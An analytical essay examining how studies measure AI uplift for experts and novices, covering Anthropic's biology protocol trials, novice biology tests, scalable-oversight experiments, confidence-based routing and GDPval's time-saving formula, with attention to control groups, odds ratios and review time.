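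Anthropic has since run longer trials with doctoral-level biologists and reports them in its system cards, which describe the testing of each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives the fullest account. The biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a published virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point marking scheme with 18 critical points, where any mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

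| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 16 hours over 4 days | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 hours over 3 days | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | Not stated | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better than those of six biologists who had only the internet. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial, which had a separate internet-only group of 11.

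No one with any of the models produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two in the Mythos Preview group had at least four. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 failures, a tenth of the 18 critical points, as a notable result. At that threshold, if a biologist had an independent 90% chance of getting each point right, about 15% of protocols would have no critical failure. At the Mythos Preview group's actual rate, the figure would be under 1%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real errors tend to cluster, but they show how a group can make many fewer mistakes and still almost never write a working protocol.

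#### The model without a biologist

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview by itself, with a wider set of tools, to see whether the participants were using its full ability. Its five protocols scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by biologists with the model. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, against 4.3 for the biologists' protocols.

The trial is too small to show that the model did better alone than with a biologist. If the biologists' work had made no difference to quality, all five of the model's protocols would land in the upper half of the biologists' range about 7% of the time by chance. But sixteen hours of work by someone with a doctorate in biology also did not measurably improve on what the model wrote by itself. Goh's and Everett's studies of doctors had much the same result.

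#### The missing control scores

Anthropic's text gives the average number of critical failures for every group except the internet-only ones, so readers can't calculate the uplift on that measure. Secondary accounts give control-group scores as shares of the 96 points, but those scores differ. One account puts the biologists with Mythos Preview at 0.64 and those with only the internet at 0.37. A summary of the card, *Section 2*, gives 0.27 for a control group and 0.68 for the model alone. Both control scores could be correct if they refer to different groups, because the card's chart includes the Opus 4.5 trial for comparison.

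If so, the choice of control group matters, because a score of 0.64 is 1.7 times 0.37 but 2.4 times 0.27. The widely repeated claim that Opus 4.5 improved biologists' scores 1.97-fold has the same weakness, since it is an accuracy ratio based on a control group of only 11 people. It also comes from secondary reports.

The first set of figures would put the uplift from Mythos Preview at 27 points and the biologists 4 points below the model alone. These numbers are best treated as rough readings of a chart until Anthropic publishes the scores in its text.

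Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less useful for this task, but the Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day, and with ten people in each group, one group may have been stronger. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is larger, at 2.3 failures, and those two groups worked under the same conditions. But Anthropic doesn't mention assigning participants at random, so part of that difference could come from who was in each group.

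### Trials with no unaided group

In a second trial of Mythos Preview, ten doctoral-level biologists, all with access to the model, had up to 16 hours for a more open-ended planning task. External experts judged how much the model had helped each person and whether the plan would work, and they rated no plan highly on both. They considered the results similar to those of earlier models.

Asking graders how much the model helped is a poor substitute for a control group, because a grader sees only the finished plan and has to imagine what the same person would have written without AI. Graders could wrongly credit the model for an excellent plan by someone who already knew the subject well, and could underestimate how much it helped a weaker participant.

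Users' opinions of the model have a similar problem. More than a dozen specialists rated the usefulness of Mythos Preview from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model provides specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Several specialists independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One cautioned that this could be partly an illusion, because people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field. A virologist may therefore be most impressed by the model's answers outside virology, where overreliance is most likely.

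### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial that seems to show AI replacing specialist knowledge. (Both names refer to the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable 5.) Six doctoral-level biologists each worked with a person skilled in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to solve a beneficial problem in plant biology with Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in the subject, and three were general microbiologists.

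Independent experts graded the plans for scientific quality and feasibility. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both. Anthropic writes that this suggests access to Mythos 5 "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". It considers the result some of its strongest evidence that the model might substitute for world-leading experts on some tasks.

With six teams, this could easily be luck. If generalists and specialists were equally good with the model, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. The result is consistent with Anthropic's reading, but also with a moderate specialist advantage that did not show up in three teams.

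Even with more teams, the trial couldn't have shown that the model removed the difference between specialists and generalists, because nobody measured that difference without the model. Specialists might have had little advantage on this problem to begin with. To find out, Anthropic would also have needed specialists and generalists working without AI, so it could check whether the gap was smaller with the model. Because the biologists worked with partners skilled in AI, the results also may not apply to a biologist working alone with a chatbot.

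The same card covers two other trials. In one, five teams worked on an open-ended planning task. Each team consisted of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high benefit from the model, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic does not describe any team that worked without the model.

The other trial did have a control group, although its participants were chemists. Seven with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet, and all of them worked independently. Anthropic reports a significant benefit but gives no scores for either group. With three people in the control group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the result considerably.

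### Estimates of time saved

In the plant biology trial, the expert graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams took 16 hours, or two working days, which is about 36 times faster if the estimates are taken at face value.

The 72.5 days is an estimate by graders who had read the finished plans, because nobody timed a team without AI. It is unclear whether the graders meant a team's working days or one person's. If they meant one person's, the estimate should be compared with the four working days the two team members spent in total, which lowers the ratio to about 18.

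The estimate could be wrong in either direction. People often underestimate how long a project will take, so the real saving could be larger. But the graders were estimating the time needed to reproduce a particular document, and a team without AI might have written a shorter, equally useful plan in much less than 72 days. Language models can quickly produce long, detailed text, so page count is no longer a good guide to how much work went into a document.

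The 16 hours may also leave out much of the time needed for verification. Specialists who tested Mythos 5 found that it invented some citations and data. In the chemistry tests, it presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source or made them up, and the only way to tell was to recalculate them. If a plan needs weeks of checking before a laboratory can rely on it, those weeks should be subtracted from the time saved.

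Elsewhere, OpenAI timed each task and found that GPT-4 saved no time, and Goh's trials found no clear saving either. Those tasks took minutes and the model was far older, so the results don't rule out a large saving on a project of several weeks. Mythos 5 probably saved the teams a good deal of time, but there is little reason to trust the factor of 36.

Anthropic could check such estimates fairly easily by asking graders to estimate how long people took to produce several plans without AI, using plans whose true times were known. If the graders guessed 70 days for a plan that took 20, readers would know how much to discount the other estimates.

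### Why developers run the trials this way

Many of these weaknesses come from security and cost. OpenAI limited its study to 100 people partly because each trial exposes more people to sensitive information and it expected to repeat the study with later models. It ran background checks on participants and confiscated the experts' phones. It kept the tasks unrelated so that nobody would learn a whole process. It withheld the marking scheme for similar reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the scheme rewards the right things.

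That matters because a marking scheme can produce score differences by itself. In an automated test of long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one task where Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped minor steps that earn points, and doesn't believe the model is less capable. This is plausible, but the same reasoning should apply when a score goes up. Biologists who use a model may gain some points by including minor steps that an unaided colleague would consider too obvious to write down.

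Anthropic runs trials with people because, in its view, success on a quiz doesn't show whether knowledge is useful in practice. It argues that a test should put people in a realistic scenario and compare the model with the most accessible alternative, the internet. Quizzes have also become less informative as models improve. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the image-based virology questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for experts, so another few points would add little information about the risk.

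The long tasks have a similar justification. Anthropic is concerned with projects that have many difficult steps, and a model that answers single questions well may still fail to help someone complete such a project. But as in Goh's trials, partial credit makes it impossible to calculate r and o, and we can't tell whether a biologist's critical failures came from the model or from ignoring its advice. The trials also stop at the written plan, so they can't test the laboratory skills needed to carry it out.

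The choice of baseline also makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. But a control group recruited in 2026 searches a different internet, which may include AI-written pages and AI-generated search answers. If these help the control group, the trial will understate the gain over 2023. However, today's internet is the more relevant baseline for someone deciding whether to buy access to a model now.

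A developer's safety team may also care less about a precise average than about whether any participant produced a workable plan. If none did, the team doesn't need a control group to answer that question. The second Mythos Preview trial makes sense for this purpose, since even the best plans had technical gaps. But a small trial can easily miss a rare success. If one biologist in ten could write a workable plan with the model, a trial with ten participants would include no such biologist about 35% of the time.

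Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that developers' results are hard to compare because their definitions, baselines and marking schemes differ. They also say that OpenAI's and Anthropic's assessments lack control groups, but OpenAI's GPT-4 study and Anthropic's virology trials had them. Their own trial, run for Amazon with non-experts, had three groups: one planned without the model, one planned with it, and one planned without it on the first day and revised its plan with the model on the second.

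This design would suit experts too, because it separately measures how much a model helps someone start a plan and how much it helps them improve one. It also needs fewer specialists, since those in the third group give both an unaided and an assisted score. But none of the groups revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may come from having another day to work.

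## Non-specialists with AI on the same kinds of question

Several studies have given a language model to people without specialist training and asked them questions that experts find hard. These studies show how much of a strong model's ability carries over to a person's final answer and how often people correct the model when it is wrong, but they can't measure how much a model improves an expert's answers.

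### Novices on eight biology tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had only the web with novices who also had several frontier models. Ten people, most with backgrounds in fields such as English, film or psychology, answered multiple-choice and short written questions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long coding or design task each.

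The ten alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next, so each person has both an unaided and an assisted score. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 to a single condition. Alternation is weaker than randomisation, but it seems unlikely to have produced gaps as large as the ones below.

People in the web-only condition could not use any language model, and they searched through Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries. People in the assisted condition could also use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. These were leading models in spring 2025. They also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. Most of those answering the written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat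 but also less reason to try hard than GPQA's contractors had.

Novices with the model scored higher than those with only web access on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, a virology design exercise lasting up to 13 hours, they averaged 53.4% and the web-only group 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the paper the exercise was based on, so most of the work was reading it. They suggest that this removed much of the model's advantage, which would make sense if a large part of a novice's difficulty is finding the right source.

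### What "4.16×" means

Novices with models were more accurate than those without, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper's abstract describes them as "4.16× more accurate", but adjusted accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

The odds ratio and the accuracy ratio are fairly close here because both scores are low, and when few answers are right, the odds are almost the same as the accuracy. The two ratios differ more as scores rise, and they already differ noticeably on the Virology Capabilities Test.

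| Measure | All tests, adjusted | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the web only | about 5% | 5.1% |
| Novices with models | about 17% | 27.7% |
| Uplift | about 12 points | 22.6 points |
| Accuracy ratio | about 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Odds ratio | 4.16 | about 7.1 |

On the virology test, the assisted odds are 27.7/72.3, or 0.383, and the web-only odds are 5.1/94.9, or 0.054, a ratio of 7.1. A writer could therefore report the same result as a gain of 23 percentage points, a fivefold increase in the score or a sevenfold increase in the odds.

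The test's all-or-nothing marking also inflates the ratios. If each question consisted of five independent statements, a person who judged 55% of statements correctly would score 5%, and one who judged 77% correctly would score 27%. In that case, the novices' accuracy on individual statements would have grown by a factor of only 1.4. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, and the assisted group was ahead on it at every checkpoint during the task. So the gain is real, but "five times as accurate" refers to whole questions and is a poor measure of how much more virology the novices got right.

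With only the web, the novices did barely better than guessing, which would score about 3% in the same simplified case. The expert virologists started at 22%, so a fivefold improvement would have required a score above 100%.

### Ahead of experts, behind the models

Four of the eight tests had scores from experts working without a language model. The assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The table shows three of these tests, all in the multi-statement format. The second covers laboratory work with human pathogens, and the third general molecular biology.

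| Test | Novices with models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3, in the test's original 2025 study) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average of several models) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

The novices had up to 90 minutes for each question on these tests, three to six times as long as the 15 to 30 minutes the expert virologists had. Experts with 90 minutes might have closed some or all of the gap, but nobody tested this. Only the comparison between the two groups of novices holds the time limit constant.

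The gaps between novices and experts are also small given how little data there is. The researchers list two participants per question, with 60 questions for virology and 40 for each of the other two tests. If that means two answers per question in each condition, the margin of error from chance alone is about 8 points for the novices' virology score and 10 or 11 points for their other scores. All three gaps fall within those margins, even before allowing for uncertainty in the experts' scores and for the same ten people giving all the answers. The safest conclusion is that models brought novices to roughly the level of unaided experts on these questions, which is still a large improvement for people who scored 5% and 10% without them on the first two tests.

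On most tests, the novices would have scored higher by submitting a good model's answers unchanged. In the equation from the first section, r is the share of the model's right answers that the person also got right with its help. If a model alone scores 49.2% and the assisted person scores 25.3%, r is at most 51% (25.3/49.2), and lower if the person corrected any of the model's errors. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%, so r is at most 70%. For the endoscopists and doctors in earlier sections, r was over 90%.

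This does not mean that the novices rejected half of the good advice they received, because they could choose among models and some will have asked a weaker one. They also wrote their own prompts, whereas researchers testing the models alone gave them the complete question in a standard format. About 83% of assisted participants tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference to the models was associated with better scores.

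Humanity's Last Exam was the one clear exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, the best model alone 21.1% and the average model 10.7%. The researchers suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but the result is too weak to count as evidence of complementarity. The test had only 18 questions, with one participant each. Five right answers would give a score of 27.8%, and someone with a 21.1% chance on every question would get at least five right about a third of the time. The researchers also stopped collecting data for this test early because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online.

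### A pair that beat both

The best-known case of people and a model together outperforming either alone comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). The study used an Anthropic chatbot that was often wrong to test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. Its method, called sandwiching, uses questions that the model answers better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model, and researchers check those answers against the experts'.

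One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from secondary school to professional level. The other used questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer, so that nobody had time to read it properly. On the exam questions, people averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, which scored 65.6% alone. On the story questions, people averaged 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, which scored 66.9% alone. In both tasks, the complementarity gain over the model alone was almost 10 points.

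The participants said they asked the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, because they found its facts more trustworthy than its long arguments or arithmetic. They also described asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the chat in between, and looking for contradictions. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

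Several features of the experiment favoured the pair. Unaided participants could not search the web, so this baseline is much lower than the ones in biology. Participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked, although scores improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the assisted questions. Each task had only five participants, and Bowman's team excluded one from each for doing far better than the rest without the model (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). They were excluded because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. But including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, and people who were already more accurate than the model had little to gain from it.

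The size of the complementarity gain also depends on how the researchers prompted the model. The model scored 57.2%, the same as the unaided people, when asked each exam question directly. It scored 61.9% with five worked examples, and 65.6% when it also wrote out 20 separate lines of reasoning and kept the one that a second model rated highest. Bowman and colleagues fairly used the highest score. If they had used only the simplest prompt, the gain would have looked like 18 points.

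### When the pair only matched the model

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 2022 data and offered a simpler explanation for the success. On the exam questions, assisted participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest, without being very good at catching its mistakes. The pattern doesn't prove this, since people probably exchanged more messages about the hardest questions. But if the explanation is right, the advantage depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't, and it will fade as models learn more.

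The team then chose questions that ordinary people would know little about. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with an OpenAI model. The researchers had picked each person's four questions so that the model alone answered exactly three correctly. People scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the model's 75%.

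The published counts are enough to work out r and o. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer, so o is 37.5%. For the overall score to be 71%, r must be about 82%. People corrected 72 of the model's wrong answers, but answered wrongly on roughly 100 occasions when the model was right.

Even the 72 rescues overstate how well people caught the model's errors. The researchers read the conversations and found that in 20 cases the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another four, the participant seemed to have clicked the opposite of what they meant. In 40 cases, about one in five of the model's errors, people had drawn contradictory statements out of the model or pieced the answer together from several replies.

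Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the other participants when the model was wrong, and scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others. The two groups' gains did not differ significantly, though only the group that didn't read the arguments scored clearly below the model.

Seven minutes per question without web access may have been too little to check the answers properly. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question. They first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, a set-up the researchers call open consultancy because the model's argument supports its own choice of answer. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its claims. Those with the list scored 73% and those without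 it 74%, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Complementarity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 9.8 points |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed stories | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 9.9 points |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | 55% | 75% | 71% | −4 points |
| Recchia and colleagues, web research | 73% (10 people) | 75% | 74% | −1 point |

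After twenty minutes of research, people were still not good judges of the model's answers. They became more confident in its answer after searching, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who checks those will find support for them. The second wave of participants received a bonus of $15 per correct answer, but this did not help them beat the model either.

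The ten people in the last row did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%, practically the same as those who had seen one. The group was small and not randomly chosen, so seeing the model's answer could have raised or lowered scores by several points. The ten people's scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, against 4 and 6 points in the two groups that had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. One explanation is that seeing the model's answer moves everyone's accuracy closer to the model's, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, but it would matter a good deal for experts.

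### Handing over the questions the model is unsure about

A system can collect answers from both a person and a model and choose between them, instead of having the person judge the model's answers. It usually chooses by confidence, keeping the model's answer when the model's confidence is high and using the person's answer when it is low. The person can answer without seeing the model's explanation, and so without being swayed by it.

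Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with more than 420 lay people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The questions came from nine existing sets, including GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, fact-finding questions and transcripts in which someone might be lying. On the 952 questions used to test routing, the model scored 68.9% and the majority answer of three people scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points (about four questions) above the model alone. The experiment was far too small to distinguish such a gain from chance, as the researchers estimated that it had a 5.4% probability of detecting one.

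One reason is that there was little to gain, since the model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either side gave it, would have scored about 78%.

The other reason is that the model's confidence did not indicate which questions those were. Handing a question to people gains a point if the model was wrong and they are right, and loses a point if the model was right and they are wrong. Based on the overall figures, people were right on roughly 29% of the questions the model got wrong and 60% of those it got right. Handing over a question therefore gains 0.29 points on average if the model got it wrong, and loses 0.40 if the model got it right. To break even, the model must have been wrong on almost six in ten of the questions handed over.

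The model was wrong on 62% of the questions on which it was least confident, just above that threshold. But unaided people got only 28.4% of them right, compared with the model's 37.7%. These low-confidence questions were mostly hard for people too. They also included disproportionately many logic puzzles and similar tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench, on which people did especially badly. On the transcripts involving deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

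People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether their answers are right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, assisted novices who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right about 45% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the low-confidence questions. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 percentage points. They gained 5.3 points on the questions it got wrong, which could be due to chance.

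*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study by an overlapping team. It covers 3,957 questions and 416 raters, using Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Most of the tasks concern AI safety, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous, so they depend less on expert knowledge than GPQA questions do.

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
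|---|---|---|
| People alone, majority or most common answer | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% (Sonnet) |
| AI wrong, people right | 8.9% of questions | 12.7% of questions |
| Perfect routing | about 78% | 78.0% |
| Tested routing, compared with the better single source | +0.4 points (best rule) | −0.3 points (average of 260 set-ups) |

The rise from 8.9% to 12.7% does not mean that people have become more useful as models have improved, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose question sets on which a model scored below 70%, since a nearly perfect model leaves nothing to study. The routing result is stronger than it looks. Routing came out slightly behind even though the average gave it an advantage by using, for each of the 260 set-ups, whichever rule did best on the test questions.

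Their most useful finding is that people did worse with AI assistance on questions the model got wrong. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% of the time after seeing three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. There was a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with a second method, in which Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers. Where the models were right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, so the overall scores barely changed. The researchers did not assign people to these conditions in a way that proves cause and effect, but the drop is large and appears with both methods.

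The correct answer was often among the candidates shown to raters. When it was, but the model's first choice was wrong, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set about deception and 16% on a set about values. They did not know which candidate was the model's first choice, so the wrong answers a model chooses apparently appeal to people as well.

### Why better models leave less to correct

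People can raise a model's score by at most the share of questions it gets wrong, and in practice they add much less because they miss many of the same questions. GPT-5-mini got 31% of the questions wrong, and people had the right answer to somewhat under a third of those, or 8.9% of all questions. If a model got 4% wrong and people had the right answer to the same proportion of its errors, they could correct at most about 1.1% of all answers. That proportion would probably be lower, because a stronger model's remaining errors are likely to be on harder questions.

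Errors also become harder to find as models get more accurate, even if the warning signal stays equally good. Suppose a signal flags 80% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the model is right 68.9% of the time, 78% of the flagged answers are wrong. If it is right 96.3% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra is on GPQA Diamond, only about 24% are. Handing the flagged questions to the people in Xu and colleagues' experiment would improve the first model's score but lower the second's, because six in ten of the flagged answers would need to be wrong for the handover to help.

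A second AI may not be a good substitute for the person. In Shi and colleagues' data, the two models' errors were more correlated with each other (0.60) than with people's errors (0.41). A perfect router, which picks the correct answer whenever either of the two has it, would score 78% to 79% with a person and a model, and 75% with the two models. People therefore know some things that the models miss, but it is hard to tell when to rely on them.

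### What carries over to experts

The same arithmetic applies to experts, but the rates may be quite different. On the GPQA Diamond questions, the lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment scored 38% individually, while the doctoral experts OpenAI recruited scored just under 70%, about the same as GPT-5-mini's 68%. Xu and colleagues say the results could be very different with experts on such questions.

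If experts were right on half the questions that a model missed, as the endoscopists in Campagner's data roughly were, they could add at most 16 points to GPT-5-mini's score on GPQA Diamond. That is nearly twice the most that lay people could add across all the sets. With a model that scores 96.3%, experts could add less than 2 points. Experts would also lose fewer points than lay people on handed-over questions that the model had answered correctly. If they were right on 70% of the model's correct answers, they would break even when 38% of the handed-over questions were model errors. In the example above, only 24% were, so handing those questions to experts would still lower the score.

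Theory gives a further reason for caution about experts. Byun and Wilder ask when a person who is unsure how good a model is can be certain of improving on their own judgement by giving the model's estimate some weight. Let δ be the weakest relationship between the model's estimates and the truth that the person thinks possible, and γ the greatest overlap between the model's errors and the person's own, both measured as covariances (how strongly two quantities vary together). Let n be the share of the variation in the person's own estimates that is error. In their basic model, an improvement is guaranteed only if

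γ < δ·n

If errors do not overlap, γ is zero and the condition always holds. If they do overlap, meeting the condition takes a better model or a person with worse judgement. With δ at 0.5, a novice whose n is 0.6 can tolerate an overlap of up to 0.3, but an expert whose n is 0.2 can tolerate only 0.1. The better someone's own judgement, the more they need to know about a model's track record before they can safely rely on it. Someone who knew exactly how the model's estimates relate to the truth and to their own estimates could benefit from any new information the model provided.

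The novices' large gains in biology don't carry over directly to experts either. If virologists who score 22.2% alone used a model well enough to match o3's 43.8%, their uplift would be 21.6 points, almost the same as the novices' 22.6. But their accuracy ratio would be 2.0 instead of 5.4, and their odds ratio 2.7 instead of 7.1. Judged by the ratios, the model would seem to help experts much less, even though it would have added nearly as many right answers and left them with a far higher score.

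None of these experiments tested whether experts would notice more of a model's errors. Experience helped the radiologists who received wrong suggestions on mammograms, and it seems likely to help a virologist who has watched the same experiment fail. But the virologist would be checking a model that had outscored most of their colleagues on questions in their own specialty.

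## How time and checking are counted

Experts can correct a model's mistakes only by checking its answers, which takes time, so accuracy alone can mislead. Experts with a model may score higher because they worked longer on each question, or finish sooner because they accepted answers without checking them. In Goh's treatment trial, for example, the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

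### What each design holds constant

Suppose an expert working alone gets 50% of questions right with 10 minutes per question and 65% with 30 minutes. With a model, the same expert gets 65% right with 10 minutes and 70% with 30. If a study allows 10 minutes per question, the uplift is 15 points. If it allows 30 minutes, the uplift is 5 points. If the expert may stop when they feel sure enough, and stops at 65% accuracy both with and without the model, the uplift is zero, even though the model saves 20 minutes per question.

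| Design | What it holds constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | Minutes spent on each question | How people divide the time between thinking and checking |
| Free time, with time recorded | Freedom to stop when satisfied | Both accuracy and time, so readers need both figures |
| Accuracy at several time points | Minutes spent, at each checkpoint | How people work, if writing down early answers affects it |
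| Payment for correct answers | The reward for being right | Time, which depends on how much a further minute of work seems worth |

Many time limits in published studies are maximums rather than fixed times. The doctors in Goh's study, for example, had up to an hour for all their cases. Researchers can adjust the results for time spent afterwards, but this can remove some of the model's real benefit, as can adjusting for answer length.

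Checkpoints give the most information because they show how accuracy grows with time. Zhang and colleagues used them in their study of novices. But a person who writes down an early answer may become attached to it, as the radiologists in Fogliato's experiment seem to have done.

How participants are paid affects how much they check their answers. A flat fee per question rewards speed, hourly pay gives them no reason to hurry, and a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check. The same model could therefore mainly save time in a study that pays flat fees and mainly improve accuracy in one that pays bonuses.

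### GDPval's formula for try, review and redo

An expert also loses time when checking leads them to reject the model's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, estimated how this affects the time saved. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs. The tasks usually require a document such as a spreadsheet or slide deck, so they are longer and less clear-cut than knowledge questions. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's output with a human expert's without being told which was which.

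The calculation imagines an expert who asks the model to do a task, reviews the output, and does the task from scratch if the output isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's own time

Here w is the chance that the output is acceptable. The expert always spends time running the model and reviewing its output, but does the task themselves only when the output fails. Suppose a task takes an expert 60 minutes alone, the model takes 1 minute, and review takes 15. If w is 50%, the task takes 1 + 15 + 30 = 46 minutes on average. If w is 25%, it takes 1 + 15 + 45 = 61 minutes, slightly longer than working without the model. The break-even value of w is about 27%, which is the model and review time divided by the time the expert takes alone.

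On the 220 tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues analysed, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. The table gives the estimated speed relative to an expert working alone, so a figure below 1 means the work takes longer.

| Model | w | Ignoring review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
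| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its output 90 times as fast as an expert, but once review and rework are included, the average time per task falls only from 404 minutes to about 360. The last column assumes that the expert keeps asking until an output passes, with the same chance of success each time. This is too optimistic for tasks the model can't do. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it is also too pessimistic in another respect, because an expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

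These are estimates, since nobody timed the whole procedure from start to finish. The experts reported their own working times, and other professionals checked those times. The review times come from graders who were ranking two or more outputs, so an expert reading only one might need less time.

The value of w is probably too low for many purposes, because it counts only outputs that graders rated better than the human's. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the human's, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If an expert accepted every usable output, w would be at least about 82%, and the work would go about 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5. Much of the estimated time saving therefore depends on whether the expert insists on work as good as their own.

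Better models raise w, but review time limits the resulting speedup. Even if w were 100%, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing each output would be only about 3.6 times as fast as before. Software development seems to have a similar bottleneck. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of more than 100,000 developers, in which coding agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. The researchers attributed the difference to human bottlenecks.

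#### The assumption of a perfect reviewer

The formula assumes that every good output is accepted and every bad one is redone. It has no term for errors that the reviewer misses, so a careless reviewer looks more productive than a careful one. In the 60-minute example, with w at 50%, if the reviewer overlooks 30% of the bad outputs, the expected time falls from 46 minutes to 37 because the expert redoes fewer tasks, but 15% of the finished work is bad.

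When two of GDPval's expert graders compared the same outputs, they agreed 71% of the time. If both were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 82% of the time. Choosing the better of two documents differs from finding an error in one and is partly a matter of taste, so these figures don't measure how many errors a reviewer would miss. But they give little reason to assume that a reviewer would miss none.

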